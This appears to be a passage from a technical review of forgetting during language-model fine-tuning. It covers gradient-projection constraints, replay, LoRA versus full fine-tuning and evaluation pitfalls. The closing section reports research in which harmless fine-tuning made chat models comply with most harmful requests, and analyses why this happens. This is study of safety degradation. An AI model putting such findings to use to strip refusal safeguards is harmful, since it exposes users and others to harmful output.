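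The constraint they study uses a small set of old examples, called the probe. The method computes the gradient h of the loss on the probe. If the optimizer proposes a step v and hᵀv is positive, the step would raise the probe loss to first order, so the method removes the part of v that lies along h:

u = v − (hᵀv / ‖h‖²)h

The remaining step u is perpendicular to h. If hᵀv is zero or negative, the method leaves the step unchanged. Computing h takes time, so some methods store it and reuse it for several steps.

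Let L be the loss on all the old examples one wants to protect, and Q the loss on the probe. With both gradients taken at the current weights, one step changes the old loss by

hᵀu + (∇L − ∇Q)ᵀu + (∇Q − h)ᵀu + r

- **hᵀu** is the part the constraint controls.
- **(∇L − ∇Q)ᵀu** is the mismatch between the probe and the real target.
- **(∇Q − h)ᵀu** is the error from a stale gradient, because the weights have moved since the method computed h.
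- **r** is the cost of taking a step of finite length on a curved loss, roughly ½uᵀHu, where H is here the Hessian of the old loss.

Adding these up over all the steps gives the exact change over the run. The constraint keeps the part it applies to at or below zero but doesn't limit the others.

This constraint uses the slope of the old loss and ignores its curvature, while the second-order estimate of forgetting does the reverse. At an exact minimum of the probe loss, its gradient h is zero, so the constraint allows any step. If the old loss is quadratic, the probe matches it perfectly, and the method computes h only once, at the start, then the stale-gradient and finite-step parts add up to exactly ½ΔᵀHΔ, the curvature estimate for the whole update.

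### A loss that grows while every check passes

Ma and colleagues prove that a constrained update can still forget, using an example with two weights and the loss ½(x² + y²), which serves as both old loss and probe loss. The weights start at (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 0). Each step for the new task would move the weights along both x and y, but the constraint removes the movement along x and leaves a movement of 0.1 along y. Eight such steps with the same stored gradient move the weights to (1, 0.8). The loss rises to 0.82, even though every step is perpendicular to the stored gradient.

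The stale gradient accounts for 0.28 of the 0.32 rise in loss. By the eighth step, the true gradient is (1, 0.7), so moving along y increases the loss, but the stored gradient still has no y component. The other 0.04 comes from the finite step size, at 0.005 per step.

If the method now recomputes h and takes eight more steps the same way, scaling their length to the new gradient, the loss again grows by 64%. After 128 steps, it is about 2,700 times its starting value. Recomputing h before every step slows the growth to 1% per step, but the loss still ends at about 3.6 times its starting value.

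They also derive a general limit. If the curvature is at most β in every direction, the probe is perfect, and the method recomputes h every r steps, the old loss rises by at most ½βr times the sum of the squared step lengths. The example reaches this limit exactly. Taking twice as many steps of half the length along the same path would halve the limit.

In a similar construction, eight steps that the constraint permits change the answer from right to wrong. The correct token starts 0.5 ahead of the only alternative and ends 0.78 behind it.

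### A constraint that held for 8,192 steps

The experiments used QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of weights compressed to 4 bits. Ma and colleagues taught Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to label film reviews with the codes A and B, in 128 steps of 16 reviews each. Before training, they selected old prompts that each model answered correctly. Mistral had 23, of which 17 tested answer formats, four translation and two facts.

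The first study applied the constraint to the actual weight change, after Adam had computed it. It used probes of 12 or 48 old examples and recomputed h every step or every eight steps. Eight runs per setting on two models gave 8,192 constrained steps, all within the numerical tolerance. The table splits Mistral's change in loss on 12 old examples outside the probe into four parts.

| Training | Controlled part | Stale gradient | Mismatch | Finite steps | Total change | Old answers kept |
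|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | +0.42 | +0.84 | −0.04 | +0.33 | +1.56 | 3.26% |
| Probe of 12, h every 8 steps | −2.10 | +1.94 | +0.33 | +0.47 | +0.64 | 3.80% |
| Probe of 12, h every step | −0.52 | 0 | +0.46 | +0.33 | +0.27 | 3.80% |
| Probe of 48, h every step | −0.60 | 0 | +0.24 | +0.34 | −0.02 | 4.35% |
| 10% replay | −6.74 | +3.74 | +0.28 | +1.16 | −1.56 | 98.37% |

When h was recomputed every eight steps, the error from using a stale gradient cancelled almost all of the benefit from the controlled part. At step 32 of an earlier run of the same kind, the constraint used a gradient that was seven steps old. According to that gradient, the constraint cut the predicted rise in probe loss from 0.0084 to about three billionths, but the current gradient on the same examples predicted a rise of 0.113 for that step. By the end of the run, the model could no longer give any of its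 23 old answers.

Recomputing h every step and enlarging the probe held the loss on the 12 examples almost level, but Mistral still retained only about one answer in 23. Loss on a broader hidden set of old examples rose by 0.32, so the 12 examples were a poor guide. Average loss can also stay almost level while particular answers become wrong, because one wrong token is enough to spoil an answer. Guaranteeing that the model keeps an answer would require every score to change by less than half the right token's lead, at each token of the answer.

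The finite-step column includes rounding error, so it doesn't measure curvature alone. Qwen kept 99.26% of its 17 old answers even with plain SFT, so there was almost no forgetting for a constraint to prevent.

### Before or after Adam

A second study on Mistral applied the constraint either to the gradient before Adam processed it or to the step Adam produced. It used 48 probe examples and recomputed their gradients every step. Some runs had one combined constraint, and others had a separate one for each of four abilities (facts, formats, translation and arithmetic).

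| Training | 23 original answers | 120 further answers, stricter scoring | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 5.43% | 3.65% | 92.40% |
| Combined constraint, before Adam | 97.83% | 54.58% | 92.00% |
| Combined constraint, after Adam | 7.07% | 3.65% | 93.20% |
| Separate constraints, before Adam | 96.74% | 77.40% | 89.01% |
| Separate constraints, after Adam | 70.65% | 24.27% | 93.55% |
| 10% replay | 97.83% | 73.96% | 93.80% |

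The stricter test required the exact answer followed by a stop. It also used new questions, on arithmetic, copying and formatting, and this change explains most of the gap between 97.83% and 54.58%. When Ma and colleagues scored the new questions by the original rule, the combined constraint applied before Adam still averaged about 54.5%.

When asked to compute 101 + 13, one model fine-tuned with plain SFT replied "B". Over eight runs, 886 of 960 replies to the further questions began with a code label after plain SFT, compared with 879 when the combined constraint was applied after Adam, 348 when it was applied before Adam, and 23 with replay. Much of this forgetting is therefore the model giving the new task's answers to other questions, much like the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found, and the old knowledge may well still be in the model.

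Why the placement matters so much is still a matter of conjecture. One plausible explanation starts from an identity that Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, used to analyse this type of constraint. When the new and old gradients conflict, projecting the new one gives

g_new + αg_old, with α > 0

A constraint applied before Adam gives the optimizer the gradient of a mixture of new and old data, so it acts like a small amount of replay. Adam carries the old gradient forward in its running averages and rescales it weight by weight, so the final step is no longer perpendicular to the old gradient and may lower the old loss. A constraint applied after Adam only cancels the predicted rise in the old loss. It removes a single direction from a step in about 42 million trainable parameters, so the rest of the step is almost the same as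 in plain SFT.

The loss curves fit this explanation. Averaged over training, loss on held-out old examples was 0.16 below its starting value when the combined constraint was applied before Adam and 0.31 above it when the constraint was applied after. But when Ma and colleagues took single steps from identical weights and optimizer states, this loss fell by 0.012 with the constraint before Adam and by 0.015 with it after. Any advantage of applying the constraint before Adam must therefore build up over many steps.

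Other experiments favour projecting after the optimizer instead. Chavan and colleagues got their best results by projecting the applied step. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that passing projected gradients through Adam caused catastrophic forgetting in reinforcement learning, and that projecting Adam's output fixed the problem.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, tested a mechanism that could explain those results. If a projection halves the gradient in a protected direction, Adam's divisor eventually halves too, and the step returns to its original size. In a model with 256 million weights that learned eight kinds of text in turn, they used the projected gradient for the step's direction but the original gradient for the divisor. This lowered their forgetting score from 11.0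 to 9.1; without protection, the score was 12.6. When tasks overlapped heavily, however, the same change at a fixed strength caused more forgetting than no protection.

These findings may be compatible. Chavan and colleagues block a large set of directions, so any movement Adam reintroduces along them is likely to do harm. Ma and colleagues block only one or a few directions, and what their constraint adds to the gradient comes from old data. No experiment has compared the two kinds of constraint in the same setting, so anyone using such a method should test both placements of the constraint.

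### Why replay can pull the model back

The constraint forbids steps that its stored gradient predicts will raise the old loss, but it never requires a step that lowers it. Once the loss has risen through staleness or curvature, nothing in the constraint brings it down again. Replay computes the old gradient at the current weights and adds it to the new one. If λ is the weight on old data and P stands for Adam's rescaling, held constant for simplicity, the step is −ηP(g_new + λg_old). To first order, replay changes the old loss by an extra

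−ηλ g_oldᵀPg_old

This is negative whenever the old gradient is not zero. Its magnitude grows as the weights move up the side of a valley, where the slope is steeper.

Replay prevents a short step from raising the old loss only if its weight λ is large enough. Suppose g_old = (1, 0), g_new = (−0.5, 1) and P changes nothing. A short step then raises the old loss by about 0.5η without replay and by about 0.25η with λ = 0.25, but lowers it by about 0.5η with λ = 1. If the curvature can be as high as 100, the second-order term can add up to 62.5η² to the old loss, so the step with λ = 1 is guaranteed to lower that loss only for η below 0.008.

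In the Mistral runs, the stale-gradient and finite-step parts were larger with replay than in plain SFT, but the downhill part outweighed them. In a related set of runs, replay also moved the LoRA matrices farther from their starting point, so it did not work by limiting how far the weights moved. Even 42 old examples among 2,048 new ones raised retention from 3.26% to 84.24%, which fits Bethune and colleagues' finding that a small amount of replay has a large effect.

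Replay needs to include the old answers as well as the old prompts. In a smaller Pythia model, Ma and colleagues found that exact recall of old facts ended at 17% with no replay, 14% with replay of only the prompts, and 79% with replay of both prompts and answers.

Replay can also act too late. When a new task begins, a model that fits the old data has almost no gradient on that data. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) describes how the new task then dominates the first steps, and the replay gradient grows only after forgetting has started. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) found sharp temporary drops in an image classifier's performance on old tasks, even when they replayed all the old data. Adding gradient projection to replay gave no clear and consistent benefit, although they had hoped it would remove the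 drops.

Final scores can hide such drops. By the end of training, Mistral kept 97.83% of its original answers both with replay and with the combined constraint applied before Adam. At step 16, it gave 91.30% of them correctly with replay but only 29.89% with the constraint. Estimates based on the endpoints also miss these drops. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports cases where performance stayed high along the straight line between two checkpoints but collapsed along the path training took.

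Replay protects only what its examples represent. *Replay on Demand* (2026), which adjusts the amount of replay during training, notes that its method can react only to forgetting that raises the loss on the available replay data. When Ma and colleagues taught Mistral to extract data into a fixed format, replay raised retention of the 23 original answers from 72.83% to 94.57% but lowered the strict score on the 120 further questions from 97.92% to 75.21%. Some of the failed replies had the right content in the wrong form, and others were wrong. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that the outcome also depends on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset and the learning rates, although replay eliminated forgetting in its toy experiment.

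### Protecting the wrong thing

An update can also satisfy its constraint and still erode an earlier ability, because the constraint protects something else. Ma and colleagues trained one Mistral adapter to classify news, then to judge sentiment, then to extract data. With OPLoRA, which protects the main singular directions of the original weights, almost none of the update was in the protected directions. Accuracy on news still fell from 85.94% just after training on that task to 74.22% after all three, and accuracy on sentiment fell from 92.97% to 70.31%.

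OPLoRA protected directions in the model's original weights, but the model learned both tasks later. With 10% replay, the two scores fell by only 0.78 and 1.56 points.

This sequence had only two runs per method, and their results differed widely. After plain SFT, the final news score was 51 out of 64 in one run and 20 out of 64 in the other. The main experiments had eight runs per method, but a single answer in the original set of 23 changes the score by more than four percentage points, and learning two code labels is a much narrower task than most fine-tuning. The large placement effect is convincing for this setting, but its size may differ in others.

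### Diagnosing a constrained run that has forgotten

A constraint that protects the old data only approximately still allows updates in some harmful directions, even when it is perfectly enforced, as PLATE's lower bound implies. The table lists what to check first, though several causes can be present at once.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The stored gradient predicts no rise in probe loss, but a fresh one does | Stale gradient | Recompute the gradient more often |
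| The fresh gradient predicts no rise, but probe loss rises | Finite steps on a curved loss | Lower the learning rate |
| Probe loss is level, but loss on other old text rises | Probe mismatch | Use a larger and more varied probe |
| Average old loss is level, but particular answers are gone | The average hides individual failures | Test the answers themselves and constrain abilities separately |
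| The gradient meets the constraint, but the weight change does not | Adam's rescaling | Measure the applied step and compare both placements |
| Old prompts get answers that belong to the new task | A shift shared by all prompts | Replay old prompts with their answers |
| An ability from earlier fine-tuning is gone, although the protected directions are intact | The constraint protects only the original weights | Add examples of that ability to the probe or replay |
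| The content is right, but exact scoring fails | A change in format or stopping | Read the outputs and check how the training data marks the end of an answer |
| Old scores drop early and then recover | The restoring pull arrives late | Replay from the first step and test intermediate checkpoints |

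## Comparing methods by what they learn and what they keep

A method can forget less than another because it learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on several classification tasks in turn. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But final accuracy averaged 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA. The LoRA models forgot almost nothing and still scored lower, so they must have learned the tasks much less well to begin with.

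A shorter update in the same direction does less damage, so a low learning rate or an early stop can look like a protective method. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calls it trivial that models which change less forget less. A useful comparison therefore measures how much of the model's earlier abilities each method keeps at the same level of learning.

### Building a learning–forgetting frontier

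Suppose method A scores 80% on the new task and 60% on the old tests, while method B scores 72% and 67%. Neither method is better on both. But if A scores 74% and 68% with its learning rate cut to a third, it beats B's only result on both. Finding such cases requires many results from each method.

1. Choose a measure of learning and at least one measure of retention, and apply them to the base model.
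2. Train with each method at several learning rates, spaced by factors of two or three. Widen the range if the best rate for the new task is at either end.
3. Test checkpoints throughout each run, and include some long runs.
4. Plot each checkpoint's learning against its retention. Drop any checkpoint that another one from the same method matches on both measures and beats on at least one. The remaining points form the method's frontier.
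5. Compare the frontiers at equal learning, over the range that both methods reach.

Each method needs its own range of learning rates. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that the best rate for LoRA was about 10⁻³, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights.

A poorly chosen learning rate also hurts some methods more than others. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for classifying unsafe prompts, with 15 runs of each. Full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points at learning rates fixed in advance. But the preset rate lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, a difference large enough to explain the whole lead. Repeating the runs made the estimate more precise but did not correct for this difference.

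The measure of learning also affects which checkpoints count as equal. When O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples of real customer tasks, the loss on held-out examples was lowest after about two passes through the data. By the eighth pass it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, although a language model grading the answers against the customers' criteria rated them as good as before or better. Two methods with the same loss might therefore produce answers of different quality. It's best to match methods on the score that matters in use and report the loss alongside it.

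Checkpoints from the middle of a run are at a disadvantage because the learning rate has not yet fallen. In a single test, O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over customer-support data, and the model scored 39% on IFEval with a falling learning rate and 15% with a constant one. Where compute allows, separate short runs, each with its own full learning-rate schedule, show more accurately what less training would do.

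Because a frontier keeps only the best results, a method with more checkpoints is more likely to score well by chance. Methods should have similar numbers of runs, and the examples used to select checkpoints should be separate from those used to report scores. Few papers report such precautions. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) reviewed 64 papers that introduced methods for training a small number of weights. Only nine reported repeated training runs for both the new method and its main rival, with the resulting uncertainty. Only seven reported choosing each method's learning rate from at least three candidates on separate validation data. Most of the others were unclear, so some may have taken these steps without reporting them.

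A frontier shows whether a method is worth using, but not whether its benefit comes from shorter updates or flatter directions.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, using both raw text and question–answer pairs. For each method, they found the learning rate that gave the best new-task performance, then varied the length of training. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, and the model trained with LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4%. On three tests of common sense and science, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% and the LoRA model averaged 61.7%.

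When the methods are compared at equal learning, the paper's results are more mixed than its title suggests. On code questions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's HumanEval score of about 50% and forgot less. On mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. On raw mathematics text, the two trade-off curves roughly overlapped until full fine-tuning scored higher on new problems without forgetting more.

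The runs behind these curves differed in length but not in learning rate. Liu and colleagues, who also used frontiers to compare optimizers, repeated the mathematics experiment on Llama 2 7B. When they ran each method at the learning rate that gave its best mathematics score, LoRA again learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. At lower rates, full fine-tuning learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

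They then plotted whole frontiers of learning against forgetting. For GPT-2 small, a model with about 123 million weights, they tried four learning rates for full fine-tuning and five for LoRA at each of four ranks, and tested a checkpoint every 300 steps. For every LoRA checkpoint, there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. The conclusion was the same for Llama 2 7B, where they tried four learning rates for full fine-tuning and four for each LoRA rank, so the advantage of full fine-tuning did not come from trying more learning rates.

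This is strong evidence that the learning rate produced LoRA's apparent advantage in mathematics. The evidence is weaker for code, where Biderman and colleagues found LoRA's clearest advantage, because the LoRA settings that Liu and colleagues list are all for MetaMathQA. Liu and colleagues also made only one pass through the data in their Llama runs, while Biderman and colleagues made up to 16.

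Shuttleworth and colleagues, who identified the intruder dimensions, found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, so underfitting can't be the whole explanation. At high learning rates, however, LoRA models with many intruder dimensions forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. Comparing the methods at equal fit is better than ignoring fit, but another full fine-tuning run with the same fit and a lower learning rate might still have kept more of the model's earlier abilities.

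The evidence on newer models is incomplete. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four customer datasets and found that LoRA and full fine-tuning eroded instruction following by similar amounts. Qwen3-8B, fully fine-tuned on customer support data, scored 73% on IFEval after two passes through the data and 34% after eight. But each method used a learning rate chosen for the new task, and lower learning rates might have revealed a difference between the methods.

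Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for six adapter methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and ran each three times. Ordinary LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, even against methods designed to preserve the singular values of the original weights. Methods that preserved those values better did not reliably forget less. The comparison didn't include full fine-tuning, so it doesn't settle the main dispute.

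None of these experiments gives frontiers for both full fine-tuning and LoRA on a model newer or larger than Llama 2 7B. It is also unclear which optimizer is best for newer models. On Qwen3-8B, O'Neill and colleagues got IFEval scores about nine points higher with Muon than with AdamW, at similar task quality. If Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 with AdamW, this result conflicts with the advice to fine-tune with the pretraining optimizer, but it comes from one checkpoint per optimizer and dataset.

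LoRA is still a good choice when GPU memory is limited. If the only reason to choose it is to reduce forgetting, full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate is worth trying first.

### Reading a results table

Even a careful table can support several different conclusions, as in the experiment where Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MetaMathQA. They tested factual knowledge with TriviaQA, NQ Open and WebQS (questions about people, places and other named things). Each score is an average over three runs and counts only exact matches to an accepted answer. CorDA and LoRA-Null are versions of LoRA that use activation covariance to choose the adapter's initial weights.

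| Training | TriviaQA | NQ Open | WebQS | Factual average | Share of original average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 16.9 | 5.9 | 25.1 | 100% | Not given |
| LoRA | 45.1 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 17.7 | 71% | 24.5 |
| MiLoRA | 48.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 19.5 | 78% | 23.0 |
| CorDA | 47.8 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 20.1 | 80% | 23.0 |
| LoRA-Null | 49.9 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 21.2 | 85% | 25.1 |
| OPLoRA | 49.1 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 19.8 | 79% | 17.9 |
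| Kim and colleagues' optimizer | 49.2 | 17.1 | 12.0 | 26.1 | 104% | 26.3 |

LoRA's 71% average describes none of the three tests well. The model kept 86% of its TriviaQA score but only 9% of its NQ Open score, and its WebQS score rose by 13%. It would be almost useless to someone who needs short factual answers to search questions.

OPLoRA kept more than LoRA, 79% against 71%, but scored 6.6 points lower on mathematics. The table doesn't show which is better, because an earlier LoRA checkpoint, or a run at a lower learning rate, might match OPLoRA's 17.9 on mathematics and keep more than 79%. LoRA-Null's advantage over LoRA is clearer because it did better on both averages, although the table has only one setting for each method. Without the base model's mathematics score, we also can't tell how much the model learned with any of the methods.

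The ranking changes with the training data. When Kim and colleagues trained on code instead, OPLoRA again kept 79% of the factual average, but LoRA kept 94%.

Better memory can't explain scores above the base model's. WebQS scores rose with all six methods, whether the training was on mathematics, code or general instructions. These 18 experiments probably didn't all teach the model facts about people and places. The base model may often have given a correct answer in a form that exact matching rejects, and fine-tuning may have made its answers shorter or more regular. Without WebQS, the share kept by Kim and colleagues' optimizer falls from 104% to 95%, which is still the best in the table.

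The same problem can exaggerate forgetting. TriviaQA and NQ Open both test recall of facts, so lost knowledge alone probably doesn't explain why LoRA lowers one score by 14% and the other by 91%. A model trained on worked solutions may write an explanation where the test requires a name. Reading a sample of the answers would help show whether this happened, as would accepting the right answer anywhere in the reply or showing the model a few examples of the required format.

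CorDA and LoRA-Null protect the model using sample text that usually comes from NQ Open, so this text may overlap with the test data. These two methods kept more of their NQ Open scores than the other three existing methods. A fair test of retention uses text unlike anything a method used to protect the model.

### Telling a lost ability from a suppressed one

A suppressed ability is still present in the weights, but the fine-tuned model no longer uses it when asked in the usual way. A better prompt or a little replay may restore it. A lost ability has to be learned again, and restoring it may require going back to an earlier checkpoint.

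The easiest way to test whether a fine-tuned model still has an ability is to try other prompts. Palit and colleagues point to earlier work in which a different prompt restored abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. A useful set of prompts includes rewordings, examples of the old task and explicit instructions about the answer's format. Even if all of them fail, the ability may still be there, since no one can try every prompt.

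A stronger test is to retrain the model briefly on a few old examples and measure its recovery on others. If retraining on some facts brings back different ones, the model can't have learned those from the retraining. For a skill such as arithmetic, the comparison should include a similar model that never had the skill, to show how much the same examples teach from scratch.

A third test uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to look for the old information in the model's internal activations. The probe may find it even when the model's answers are wrong. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model can still use it.

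Editing the weights can also reveal a suppressed ability. Deleting part of the medical Qwen model's update restored most of the model's GSM8K score without any arithmetic training, so most of its arithmetic ability had survived fine-tuning.

### Losing the answers or losing the ability to choose between them

For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the output probabilities can separate two kinds of failure. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, split the loss on the old task as follows:

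loss = −log P(right answer, given that the answer is an old one) − log P(any old answer)

They call the first term confusion and the second leakage. Suppose a model classifies reviews as "good" or "bad" and gives the right label a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2. Its loss is 0.51, with 0.29 from confusion and 0.22 from leakage. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.09 and 0.01. The loss has risen to 2.41, but confusion has fallen to 0.11. The model now distinguishes good reviews from bad ones better than before, although it rarely outputs either label.

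Ruscio and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In 18 runs, they trained three small language models to classify film reviews by sentiment and then news by topic. During the news training, leakage increased in all 18 runs, while confusion decreased in 16. When the two tasks used different labels, all three runs of Pythia-410M ended with zero accuracy on the reviews. When the model could choose only between the two review labels, its accuracy was 63%, 78% and 81%. Guessing would give about 50%, so some of the ability had survived.

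They also traced the source of the leakage. Adam bases each step on a running average of gradients, so old gradients keep moving the weights after the model has changed. In all 13 runs they analysed step by step, the stored gradients lowered the probability of the old answers overall, while the current gradient raised it. Most of the harm came from older gradients of the new task.

To test this, they erased the stored average at several points and kept the length of the next step the same. Over longer stretches of training, erasing the average lowered the final loss on the old task, mainly by reducing leakage. The benefit depended on how well the model had learned the new task, so a fair test of erasure as a training method would still need a frontier showing old-task loss at each level of new-task learning.

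### Fast suppression and slow loss

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long old knowledge lasts after it disappears from a model's output. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with nested grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of those rules. For example, each symbol could expand in six ways in the original language, and the fine-tuning text used only three of them.

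The models soon stopped producing the three excluded forms almost entirely. But when one appeared in a prompt, they still treated it much like an equivalent permitted form and used it to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

Changing the learning rate η helped explain the gap. Each Adam step moves a weight by roughly η, so moving it a distance D takes about D/η steps if the steps all point the same way and about D²/η² if their directions are random. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time taken by directed change and quadruple the time taken by random drift. In the experiments, suppression scaled with the learning rate as directed change would, and the loss of internal representations scaled as random drift would.

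Halving the learning rate should reduce random drift by about 30% for the same directed change in the output. This may be one reason why lower learning rates preserve more of a model's earlier abilities at equal new-task performance, although Luo and colleagues did not compare models at equal performance. Pulling the weights toward their pretrained values slowed or prevented the later loss of abilities without changing the early suppression. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, made that loss happen earlier.

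The researchers found a similar sequence in a small transformer pretrained on English and French and fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only later. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before this deterioration began, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned to use one style of code formatting, the two stages were distinct only in some cases. It is therefore still unknown how long a large model keeps a suppressed ability.

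Some old knowledge returns without further training on old data. In Palit and colleagues' small transformer, recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shared shift that hid the old facts began to interfere with the new ones too, and training reversed it.

How long the collapse lasted depended on when the model learned the new facts. If two methods learn at different speeds, a test at step 500 might measure one during its collapse and the other after its recovery, and a later test could reverse their ranking. Ma and colleagues' constrained Mistral runs also recovered many of their old answers between step 16 and the end of training.

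### A checklist for claims of less forgetting

- Test the base model on the new task and on every old one, with the same prompts and scoring as the fine-tuned models.
- Tune the learning rate separately for each method, and compare retention at the same new-task score.
- Measure the pretraining loss on varied text that no method used for training or protection. It can reveal damage to abilities that nobody thought to test.
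- Test several unrelated abilities, report every score as well as the average, and read some of the answers. If a score collapses, try other prompts and brief retraining before concluding that the ability is lost.
- Follow both learning and retention from the first steps to well beyond the point where the new task stops improving.
- Repeat each run with several random seeds and report the spread. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, five of the 15 LoRA runs did at least as well as the worst full fine-tuning run, so a single pair of runs could have hidden the average difference.
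- If someone will fine-tune the model again, train it on further tasks and retest all the earlier ones after each. In the BERT experiments, full fine-tuning lost 14 points on one earlier task and 24 on another, so testing only one of them would have been misleading.

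## Keeping safety behaviour through fine-tuning, and abilities through safety training

Most chat models go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data is harmless. Safety training can also lower a model's general abilities, an effect called the alignment tax.

When a safety-trained model is fine-tuned, the loss to protect is the safety loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the desired replies to harmful requests. During safety training, the loss to protect is the one on general text and tasks. These losses have different Hessians, so an update can lie in a flat direction of one and a sharp direction of the other. A small rise in pretraining loss is therefore not evidence that a model still refuses the requests it should.

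### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning aligned models on ordinary instruction data made them refuse fewer harmful requests, even when users did not intend this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, then counted how often each model complied with the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark.

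| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

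Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which fits Qwen after 100 examples but not Llama. Llama lost almost 14 points on MMLU, and after 5,000 examples it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The settings for full fine-tuning were evidently harsh, and gentler ones might have preserved more refusals. LoRA's advantage is also uncertain, because the comparison tested each method at only one setting and did not match how much the models learned.

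Fine-tuning damages safety partly because the new gradients conflict directly with it. Guo and colleagues also trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose initial gradients conflicted least with safety. Harmful compliance was usually lower than with random examples, but it still exceeded 52% in every setting they tried.

Much of the lost behaviour seems to be still present but suppressed. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to zero. In a version of Llama with extra safety training, starting each reply with an apology lowered compliance from 59.6% to 2.1%. The apology result is weaker evidence, because almost any language model tends to continue an apology as a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that models that take spoken input could still detect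 harmful requests after fine-tuning but refused fewer of them.

### A limit on safety damage

If the model already gives the desired replies with the right probabilities, the safety loss has no slope at the starting weights. An update Δ then raises this loss by about ½ΔᵀF_AΔ, where F_A is the Fisher matrix computed on safety data. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues build a framework on this expression in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. The updates that keep the estimated increase below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, which is long in directions where the loss is flat and short in directions where it curves sharply.

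Batra and colleagues also derive how much such a limit reduces new-task performance. They call this reduction the alignment tax, although most researchers use the term for the general ability lost in safety training. They also find that the damage from a series of updates grows quadratically.

On Llama-3-8B, predictions from the quadratic estimate explained 99.1% of the variation in safety degradation across 30 tasks. This strongly supports the estimate, but it does not separate the effect of the update's direction from the effect of its size. If some tasks moved the weights much farther than others, the squared length of the update alone might also have predicted the damage well.

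### How a path bends into a sensitive direction

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning can move the weights along directions in which the safety loss is sharp, even if there are only a few such directions and fine-tuning starts at right angles to all of them. They argue that the path can curve into these directions because the gradient changes as the weights move.

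Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and H_ft the Hessian of that loss. With very small steps, training for a time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) first moves the weights by about −tg. This changes the gradient from g to about g − tH_ft g. Adding up the movement along the path gives

θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²H_ft g + an error of order t³

Let P be the projection onto the sensitive directions. If Pg = 0, the first term contributes nothing there, and the displacement in those directions is about ½t²PH_ft g. If the safety loss has curvature λ along that displacement, the cost is

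½λ × ‖½t²PH_ft g‖² = ⅛λ‖PH_ft g‖²t⁴

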